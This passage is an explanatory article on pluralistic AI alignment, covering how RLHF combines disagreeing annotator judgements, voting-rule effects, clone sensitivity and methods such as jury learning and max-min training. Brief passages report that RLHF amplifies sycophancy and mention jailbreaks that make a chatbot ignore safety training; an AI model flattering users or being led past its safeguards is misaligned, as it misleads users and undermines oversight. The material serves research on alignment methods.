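# Simulated Deliberation and the Aggregation of Annotator Judgements in Pluralistic AI Alignment

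## What is being compared, and why do people judge AI answers differently?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of the field that starts from the fact that people's values differ. These differences matter in practice because developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people (annotators, or raters) to judge a model's answers and then train the model on those judgements. When annotators disagree, the developer can combine their separate judgements by a fixed rule (aggregation) or have people exchange reasons before anyone records a position (deliberation). Some researchers now use language models to simulate this exchange in people's place.

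### How human judgements train a model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe how it works. One can break it into four steps:

1. Collect judgements. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Some variants ask for a ranking or a score instead.
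2. Combine them. Where several annotators judged the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, note. A developer can also pass every judgement on to the next step, and the fitting then does the combining.
3. Fit a reward model. This is a neural network that gives any response a score, r. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judgements.
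4. Train the system. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces responses with high scores.

A value dispute enters at the first step, when annotators who want different things compare the same two responses, and becomes hard to see at the second and third. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume people's preferences reflect one true reward function, with some noise, so each response gets one number. Annotators might split evenly over a pair because they see little difference between the responses, or because each half strongly rejects the other half's choice. The fitted scores are tied in both cases. The developer has also decided whom to ask and by what criterion they should judge before any comparisons are made.

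Take a user who asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. Response A takes a side, response B sets out both sides, and response C declines to answer. One hundred annotators rank the three:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | C | A |

These ballots don't record why 45 people put A last. They may hold the opposite view on assisted dying, or share A's view but think a chatbot should not take sides.

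### Three families of method

| | Who speaks | Who may change their mind | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Annotators, each alone | Nobody, since there is no exchange | Separate judgements and the result of the rule |
| Supported deliberation | Real people, with help from software or an AI mediator | The people taking part | Their position after discussion, sometimes also the one before |
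| Simulated deliberation | Language models that stand in for people | No person; only the models' text can shift | A transcript and a final position that researchers attribute to the people described |

Under aggregation, the hundred annotators never learn how the others ranked the responses or why. A rule such as a mean, a majority vote or a fitted reward model combines only their rankings. If an annotator ranked A last because a relative died in hospital, that reason reaches neither the other annotators nor the rule.

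In supported deliberation, the same hundred people would talk, perhaps in small groups, while software summarised their arguments or drafted a statement for them to amend. Some might then rank the responses differently or ask for a fourth response. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from one person at a time, and they acknowledge that group deliberation may yield different outcomes.

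Simulated deliberation replaces the hundred people with language models. Each model receives a persona, a description of the person or group whose standpoint it should answer from, and the models then write messages to one another. Models can also discuss a question without standing in for anyone. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) describes RECONCILE, a method in which several different models discuss a question over multiple rounds to arrive at a broader answer. The variety in RECONCILE comes from differences between the models.

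The last two families are easy to confuse because both produce a transcript full of reasons. But a finding that real people soften their views after a discussion doesn't show that models with personas would soften in the same way, or for the same reasons. That has to be tested separately.

### Where disagreement comes from

Annotators can disagree for reasons that have little to do with their values. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) survey the labelling of toxic comments. They summarise an earlier scheme with four sources of disagreement: carelessness, ambiguity, missing information and the annotator's subjectivity, which covers identity and beliefs.

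Carelessness may be more common than one would hope. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. Ambiguity arises when the task allows more than one reading. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of "Berlin decided", where an annotator may label Berlin a location or an organisation unless the guidelines specify which. The same paper illustrates missing information with a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the annotator may not know. A conflict of values occurs when annotators read the item in the same way and know the same facts but still want different things.

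All four could explain the assisted-dying ballots. Some annotators may have clicked through in a hurry. Some may have taken "assisted dying" to mean that a doctor prescribes a lethal drug, and others that a doctor administers it. Annotators may not have known whether the user was a student writing an essay or a patient with a diagnosis. And some may believe that the law should never permit assisted dying.

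Zhang, Guo and colleagues divide these cases into reducible disagreement, which shrinks as annotators get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible disagreement, which does not. Removing the reducible part brings the data closer to what annotators think. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends better instructions where the instructions were unclear, and reprocessing or filtering where the data were insufficient. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over many judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) accepts that aggregation recovers a real signal in such cases, and that these plausibly include many RLHF tasks with clear differences in quality.

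A conflict of values remains however many annotators the developer asks. If a thousand annotators judged answers about assisted dying instead of a hundred, the majority label would still mostly show which camp had more members in the pool. Better instructions are a doubtful remedy, although *Data Annotation as Measurement* lists them for subjectivity as well as for ambiguity. They can produce agreement. If a developer told annotators that a chatbot must never take sides on contested legislation, response A would lose every comparison. The developer's policy may be sensible, but it would replace the annotators' own views in the data.

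Experts also don't always agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes the disagreement to differing frameworks and norms rather than to demographics.

Annotators of ordinary training data can disagree for reasons other than their values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the individual judgements behind two RLHF datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of responses, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then assigned causes to samples of these pairs, often several to a pair. Response length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, underspecified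 prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about taste, and neither annotator error nor moral conflict accounted for most of it. A user who likes short answers can ask for them, so the case for a method that takes as much work as deliberation probably rests on a smaller class of questions, such as assisted dying. Developers can easily lose these questions when they filter their data. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and that filter can remove value disputes along with mistakes.

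### Disagreement along group lines

If raters disagreed only because some were careless, we would not expect their disagreements to follow race or gender. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides safety ratings that can be used to test this. Its more balanced part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each of 123 US raters judged every conversation on 16 safety questions, and a "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe. The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving the same label throughout, which left 104. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation, far too few to compare groups.

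In one of the conversations studied in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user proposed to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Sixty-one raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

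Across all 350 conversations, group differences are weaker and appear mainly for combinations of race and gender. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else, so a result above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To check whether chance could explain the results, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and recomputed the figure. White men scored 1.26, Latine women 1.20, White women 0.75 and Asian women 0.54. Age alone and gender alone gave no significant result. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the pool as a whole. The pool included only nine White men, however, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. A group pattern also does not show whether any particular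 label is sincere, and Aroyo and colleagues concede that separating sincere belief from error needs more work.

These effects are also small compared with the differences between individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single demographic attribute explains more than 1.7% of the variation in labels within a DICES item, or more than 6.2% in any of the three datasets they examined. Belonging to the same group changed two raters' rate of agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, instead clustered raters by values inferred from their past judgements. These clusters predicted ratings far better than demographic groupings of the same size. In simulated deliberation, a persona built only from age, race and gender will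 therefore probably miss most of what makes a person disagree.

PRISM covers more than safety labels and includes participants from outside the United States. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and score the replies. The researchers encouraged them to raise topics that touched on their values or that people around them would disagree about. The ranking of the models varied by participants' region, with mistral-7b rising seven places among participants in Africa and llama-7b falling seven in Asia. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when the opening round offered up to four replies.

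Refusals lowered a reply's score more than disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did. Annotators might therefore mark response C down for refusing, whatever they think about assisted dying. But refusals, formatting and similar features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer who accepts that people will keep disagreeing still has to decide how a model should handle that disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible aims.

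Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A model succeeds when its output covers all such answers and no others. Two measures of this are the share of reasonable answers that the output includes and the share of its included answers that are reasonable. Response B attempts this, though "both sides" might leave out people who would allow assisted dying only for the terminally ill. Overton pluralism is difficult because somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision makes weak positions look as well supported as strong ones.

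Steerable pluralism means that a model adopts a view on request. The model is given a question and an attribute, such as a religion or a school of thought, and should produce a response that follows from that attribute. The response succeeds if it is faithful to the attribute, which human judges or specially trained reward models can score. A user who asks for the case that a Catholic bioethicist would make should get that case, not a survey of opinion. Crude attributes can lead to stereotyped responses, and the developer still has to decide which views the model should not adopt.

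Under distributional pluralism, a model should be as likely to give each possible answer as a member of the population is. In Shetty and colleagues' example, if 80% of people oppose reducing immigration and 20% support it, a model asked whether to reduce it should answer "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time. The smaller the statistical distance between the model's distribution of answers and the population's, the better the model has done. This makes sense for simulating a survey, but it is less clear what it means for a general chatbot, which has no obvious target population. A model that matched the public perfectly would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. The 55–45 split over assisted dying could not serve as the target anyway, because those ballots rank three responses and do not record what anyone thinks the law should be.

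A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. A model that always gives response B may do well on Overton pluralism, but it will never reproduce the proportions of "yes" and "no" in a population. Current training does not seem to deliver the other two aims by default. Sorensen found that instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, makes models worse at steering to subjective judgements and at matching the distribution of people's answers. Without this stage, however, models follow instructions poorly.

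## What happens to disagreement when judgements are averaged or put to a vote?

A developer who has a hundred rankings of the three answers about assisted dying can train the reward model on every judgement or only on the majority's choice between each pair of answers. These procedures amount to different voting rules, and they pick different winners from the same rankings. Both rules come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what that theory implies for training on human feedback.

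### Fitting the scores

The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A to B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). The developer finds the scores by minimising a loss. Each comparison adds log(1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser)) to the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability of the annotator's choice. A comparison adds 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner's score is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2.

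With only two responses, the majority's choice always gets the higher score. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) sets out that if a share p of annotators prefers the first response, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)). For A and B alone, the gap is log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20 in A's favour. The majority's choice can score lower only when the loss adds up comparisons among three or more responses.

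### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. It takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. The running example gives these figures:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score against the other two | Majority contests won |
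|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 2 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 1 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | 0 |

B has the highest Borda score, although most annotators prefer A to it. Suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons between responses drawn at random from a pool, and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. The Bradley–Terry scores then rank the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short:

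1. Raise the score of one response, y, by a tiny amount. In comparisons with another response z, the loss falls where annotators chose y and rises where they chose z. The net rate of change is σ(r_y − r_z), the model's predicted chance that y wins, minus the share of annotators who actually prefer y.
2. At the lowest point of the loss, no small change to a score can help. These differences must therefore average to zero over the pool, so the average predicted win rate of y equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
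3. The average predicted win rate depends only on the response's own score and on the pool, and the pool is the same for every response. A higher score always gives a higher predicted win rate.
4. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and the reverse.

Fitting the model to the hundred ballots, with A's score set at 0, gives B a score of about 0.53 and C about −0.99. These scores imply that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when everyone does. The two errors cancel, so B's average across the two pairs is still 72.5%, as step 2 requires. A single score per response can't reproduce all three pairwise percentages, so the fitted model matches the averages but gets some of the pairs wrong.

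Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in 1929, in work on ranking tournament players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF in terms of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They also close a gap in the proof. If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score rises and never reaches a minimum. A small penalty on large scores fixes this and leaves the ranking in Borda order.

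Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. They are trained on few comparisons and use one set of parameters to score every response to every prompt, so a change that improves one score alters others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make a fitted model rank two responses the wrong way round even when every annotator prefers the same one. The proof covers reward models that take a weighted sum of fixed features, and later work extends it to richer models. It shows that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing the goal of training, which a particular model may not reach.

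### Taking the majority first

Suppose the developer replaces each pair's split with its majority label. The 55–45 split between A and B becomes 1–0, and so does the 100–0 split between B and C. The proof above still applies, but it now needs the penalty on large scores, because A wins every contest. A response's average win rate is now the share of majority contests it wins. Ranking responses by that share is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. A wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A ranks first.

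The Copeland rule ignores margins, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a unanimous one, but it guarantees that a response which beats every other response head to head comes first. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) say a good rule should have this property, and they recommend majority labels for datasets with several annotators per pair. They also use the Copeland rule to explain why RLHF works as well as it does. In most datasets, they argue, only one annotator judges each pair, so every label is already 1–0 and ordinary fitting unintentionally coincides with the Copeland rule.

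That explanation has a weakness, because one annotator's judgement is a poor guide to what the majority of a population prefers. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator judges each of the three pairs in the running example. A wins both its contests only 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). B wins both of its contests 45% of the time, since it always beats C and beats A whenever the annotator for that pair is one of the 45 who prefer B. In the remaining 25% of cases each response wins once, so there is a cycle with no clear winner. B therefore comes first more often than A, although a majority prefers A. Over many such draws, each response's average win rate is again its Borda score. The theorems don't settle whether a reward model trained on many thousands of single judgements behaves more like Copeland or more like Borda. That probably depends on how far the model averages over similar responses.

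An and colleagues want developers to choose the voting rule deliberately. They designed a loss that approximates the Copeland rule and another for the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. So far they have tested both losses only on synthetic preferences.

### How the pool of responses affects the winner

A Borda score depends on which alternatives a response meets. Suppose the pool holds many responses of types A, B and C, in shares a, b and c, and count a comparison between two responses of the same type as a tie. The scores are then:

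- A: 0.5a + 0.55b + 0.55c
- B: 0.45a + 0.5b + c

Since the shares add up to 1, B's lead over A is 0.5c − 0.05, where c is the share of refusals. B wins only if refusals make up more than a tenth of the pool. The outcome doesn't depend on the separate shares of A and B or on anything about assisted dying.

In a pool of ten type A responses, nine type B responses and one refusal, A leads B by 0.525 to 0.500 in average win rate. If the developer samples two more refusals that differ only in wording, B moves ahead by 0.545 to 0.527, even though no annotator has changed their mind. The added refusals help B because everyone prefers B to a refusal, whereas only 55% prefer A to one. Copies can also hurt the response they copy. If the developer starts with one response of each type and adds eight paraphrases of B, the refusal's share of the pool falls below a tenth and A overtakes B. Under the Copeland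 rule, A stays first in all of these pools because a majority prefers it to B and to the refusals.

Language models produce many near-duplicates because they tend to repeat the same few answers in different words. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that, under the standard way of fitting rewards, adding one near-copy can noticeably change the scores of existing responses. In a demonstration, they had a language model respond to the prompt "Describe Paris" and also play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that focused on romance received the highest average reward at first, but after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions that focused on art did.

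Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that are close to many others. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. When a near-copy of a response is added, the two split roughly the weight the original had, and the other weights barely change. In the Paris demonstration, this weighting kept the rewards for the three topics about the same with and without the duplicates.

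The demonstration used simulated annotators and a dataset built to contain clones, and the researchers say it does not show how often clones cause problems in practice. The remedy also needs a way to measure how close two texts are. Halpern and colleagues point out that this moves the difficulty from finding duplicates to deciding when two responses count as similar. In the running example, reworded refusals would no longer change the result, but whether refusals as a group get more than a tenth of the weight would still depend on the distance measure chosen.

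### Compromise or blandness?

The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options. B wins in the running example because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people put A below even a refusal. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a five-person example with the same pattern. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets seven pairwise wins to blue's six, so red wins even though most of the group likes blue best.

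Critics object that such a rule favours bland responses, because one that everyone finds tolerable can beat a distinctive one that many people love and many others dislike. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest that this could help explain why chatbots often give answers that feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training. This is a plausible prediction from the theorem, but they offer no experiment that separates the effect of the voting rule from the effects of safety training, written guidelines or annotators' own preference for caution.

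On a question like assisted dying, the case for compromise is fairly strong, because the same chatbot talks to people in both camps and those who reject its answer can't elect a different one at the next vote. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to every annotator, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. Multiplying the two halves' benefits instead penalises unequal outcomes. It gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so a developer who uses this method prefers the one with broad approval.

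The dispute is partly about whether comparisons with C should affect the choice between A and B. A defender of Borda can say that these comparisons are useful because they show that the 45 would rather have a refusal than A, while the 55 still prefer B to a refusal. A defender of majority rule can reply that 55 people prefer A to B, and that a response nobody would deploy should not overturn their choice. This reply is stronger because the Borda winner depends on which responses are in the pool. If the developer had no reason for choosing the share of refusals, it is hard to call the winner a considered compromise.

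Neither rule accounts for how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms students who need the money. B can count as a compromise because some annotators rank it second, but the Borda rule has no middle option to favour when users choose between only two kinds of content.

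More data of the same kind would not solve this. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the average value that the annotators place on the responses. The loss may still be modest in ordinary cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) shows theoretically that RLHF can get close to the greatest possible average usefulness if the responses in the training data come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Disagreement therefore does not necessarily make RLHF fail, but a small group can still lose a lot when the average is high, as in the Pell Grant case.

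### How later training magnifies small gaps

When the developer trains the language model on these scores, a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting behaviour. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's score. A weaker penalty means a larger β, so the scores change the probabilities more.

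Suppose annotators split 51–49 over two responses that the starting model produces equally often. The fitted scores differ by only 0.04. With β = 1, the trained model reproduces the split and gives the first response 51% of the time. With β = 50, it gives that response 88% of the time, even though the annotators were almost evenly divided.

The same thing happens with the assisted-dying scores. If the starting model produces A, B and C equally often, training with β = 1 gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. With β = 5, B rises to 93% and A falls below 7%, although 55 of the 100 annotators ranked A first. Majority labels would have pushed the model towards A instead. In both cases, how often a user sees the losing view depends more on β than on how many annotators hold it.

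Minority views can also disappear because the starting model rarely expresses them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". Suppose the starting model can answer only A or B, and gives B 99% of the time. Even if the reward model has learned the annotators' 55–45 preference for A exactly, training with β = 1 raises A from 1% to 1.2%.

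Training can magnify biases as well as values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how people's bias towards answers that agree with them passes into the reward and then grows in later training. Like the calculations above, that analysis assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. Deployed systems only approximate these conditions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

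### What a model learns from disputed labels

The examples so far come from theory and small constructed cases. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied how disagreement among real annotators affects a trained model. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they were not unanimous on nearly half of the training posts.

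The test set contained 950 disputed posts. In 405 of them, or 42.6%, the annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Posts labelled "offensive" were also disputed most often, at 67.9%, compared with 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts. The researchers conclude that disagreement concentrates where annotators have to decide how bad an offensive post must be before it counts as hate. This seems right, but the concentration is moderate. An even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put up to a third of the disputes at this boundary, and in most disputed posts at least one annotator chose "normal".

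The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence about why they differed. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of pairs of annotators in which one had labelled a post hateful and the other offensive. In 58.2% of these pairs, at least half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This overlap fits a difference in thresholds better than careless reading. But with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers could not rule out error in any given case or tell whether the thresholds varied with cultural background.

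They then trained two versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the same posts. One version learned from majority labels and the other from soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. A 2–1 split, for example, becomes 67% and 33%.

| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary |
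|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |

Accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points in both versions. Keeping the proportions of annotators' labels made the model somewhat less confident in its wrong answers but did not improve its accuracy. A third version, which learned each annotator's labels separately, did slightly worse on disputed posts.

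Accuracy requires one right answer per post, and on a disputed post that answer may have won by only two votes to one. Three other annotators might have produced a different majority, so even a perfect model of the population would fail to predict some of these labels. The fall in accuracy is therefore not a direct measure of lost minority views. A better test of soft labels would measure how closely the model's probabilities match the annotators' proportions. The lower confidence suggests some improvement in that match, but accuracy can't show it.

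Muhumuza and colleagues argue that developers should change the annotation task, for instance by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5. They predict that this would reduce disagreement at the boundary between the two labels, but they have not tested this prediction. A scale would let two annotators agree that a post is a 4 even if they disagree about what to call it. A platform that removes hateful posts and leaves up offensive ones would still have to decide whether a 4 stays up.

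## Can a method that counts judgements keep minority views?

Researchers have proposed several repairs that keep more of the disagreement than a majority label or a single score does. These are the main five:

| Method | Input | Rule | Output | What it still discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several judgements of each item | Train on the share of annotators who chose each answer | A predicted split | Who disagreed, and why |
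| Annotator-level model | Judgements marked with the annotator's identity | Predict each annotator's judgement separately | One prediction per annotator | Annotators' reasons |
| Jury learning | The same, plus annotators' characteristics | The designer fills the seats, and a formula combines the jurors' predicted votes | One verdict, with a breakdown by juror | The views of outvoted jurors and of people without a seat |
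| Distributional preference learning | Ordinary comparisons, without identities | Fit a range of scores to each response | A range of scores | Who would give which score |
| Max-min training | Comparisons sorted by group | Make the worst-off group as well off as possible | One trained model | The groups' sizes and the disagreement within them |

### From shares to individual annotators

A classifier trained on soft labels can predict that 55% of annotators would choose response A and 45% response B. Soft labels help a reward model less, because fitting its scores to a soft label of 55% gives the same average loss as fitting them to 55 separate judgements for A and 45 for B. The scores therefore still follow the Borda rule, and later training still magnifies the gaps between them.

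A soft label also does not record who disagrees. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a comment that targets LGBTQ+ people. A designer may want to give more weight to LGBTQ+ annotators, but cannot do so from a 60–40 split alone. Gordon and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, based on the comment's text and what the data show about the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to.

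The training data came from a set of 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators, from a pool of 17,280, had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. On new comments, the predictions of an ordinary classifier, which gives one prediction for everybody, were off from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. The error was 0.81 for a version that used only the annotators' groups and 0.61 for the full version. Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, which fits the earlier finding that demographic groups explain little of the variation in labels.

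The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 1.12 points for Black annotators' ratings and 0.83 for Asian annotators'. The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. However, such a model fills gaps in one annotator's record with similar annotators' ratings. Gordon and colleagues warn that this can erase unusual views, especially in small groups with little data.

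### A jury of predicted votes

An annotator-level model produces thousands of predictions for each comment, but a platform has to make one decision. Gordon and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The designer describes who should fill each of, say, twelve seats. A description can be broad ("a woman") or narrow ("a Black conservative woman").
2. The program draws annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them.
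3. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median jury's result.

The program can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. This shows the designer how much the verdict depends on the jury's makeup.

The researchers asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the 18 responses. Non-White annotators' share of these juries was 2.9 times their share of the dataset. The juries' decisions on whether a comment was toxic differed from the ordinary classifier's for 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on those comments and 37.2% of the time on the rest.

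This shows that the choice of method matters most for divisive comments. It doesn't show how much the make-up of the juries matters, because the ordinary classifier differs from them in how it makes predictions as well as in whose views it reflects. Some decisions might have changed even if the juries had kept the dataset's original mix of annotators.

The formula that combines the votes matters too. In this study, a comment counted as toxic if the jury's average rating was at least 1. Suppose three of twelve jurors rate a comment 4 and the other nine rate it 0. The average is exactly 1, so the comment counts as toxic, although a majority vote would have found it non-toxic by nine to three. Averaging protects a minority that objects strongly, but only when the scale records strength and the threshold is low. Despite the name, these juries do not deliberate, and the annotators take no part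 in the verdict.

### Scores with a range

Many datasets do not record which annotator made which judgement. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to detect disagreement without that information. Its reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, with a probability for each. A wide range suggests hidden context, and so possible disagreement.

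They tested the method on a dataset that combined two kinds of judgement. Some raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and others the response that did not comply with a harmful request. The model was not given the instruction behind each comparison, but its ranges still showed where the two aims conflicted. This helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training, because many of them make helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. When the researchers penalised responses with uncertain scores, the reward model ranked jailbroken responses first much less often.

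This test involved a conflict between two sets of instructions, so it gives only indirect evidence about conflicts between groups of people. Penalising wide ranges would count against response A, which 45 annotators put last. But it would also count against a response that a minority loves and the majority dislikes, because that response has a wide range too. A minority could therefore block answers more easily than it could get its own preferred answer chosen.

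Later work tries to serve the individuals whose views make up the range. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) note in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that distributional preference learning mainly detects hidden context and does not adapt a system to a new user. Their method turns each behaviour into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the directions that better predict those answers.

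Kalra and colleagues tested this method on simulated control tasks, such as driving on a motorway and moving a robot arm, not on language. The method predicted new users' preferences better than an earlier one that needs annotators' identities. Personal weights suit cases where each user can have a different result, but a platform that must either remove a post or leave it up still has to combine the weights.

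### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training is for the case in which everyone gets the same model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) points out that a developer with a separate reward model for each group still needs a way to train one system for all of them. It uses the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. The developer fits a reward model to each group's comparisons and uses it to estimate the average score that group would give the system's responses. Training then raises the lowest of these averages, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

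Suppose the two camps in the assisted-dying example value the responses as follows:

| | A (takes a side) | B (sets out both sides) | C (declines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger camp (55 people) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Smaller camp (45 people) | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A chatbot that always gives B has the highest average value per person, but the larger camp gets 2 and the smaller camp 3. Without the penalty, the max-min rule gives A a quarter of the time and B the rest, so both camps get 2.25. The majority is worse off under B, so here the rule moves the chatbot towards A, the majority's favourite.

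The result does not depend on the sizes of the camps, so it would be the same with 99 people in one camp and one in the other. This protects small minorities, but it also means that the result depends heavily on how groups are defined. Suppose the developer recognises a third group of just two people, who value a refusal at 3 and the other responses at 0. The chatbot now has to refuse 45% of the time, and every group's value falls to 1.35.

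The rule also needs scores that are comparable between groups, which comparisons between responses don't provide. If the developer adds 1 to all of the smaller camp's scores, the reward model predicts the same choices, but the smaller camp looks better off and A's share of the responses rises from a quarter to a half. The developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group, because more comparisons can't settle it.

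### Updating the jury as values change

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, combines several of these ideas and adds a way to keep the result up to date. A system trained on the values of 1956, Freedman argues, would seem repressive today, and its continued use would hold back moral change. Repeating the whole training process whenever values shift would be expensive. The proposal therefore separates the costly part, which the developer does once, from a cheap part that can be repeated:

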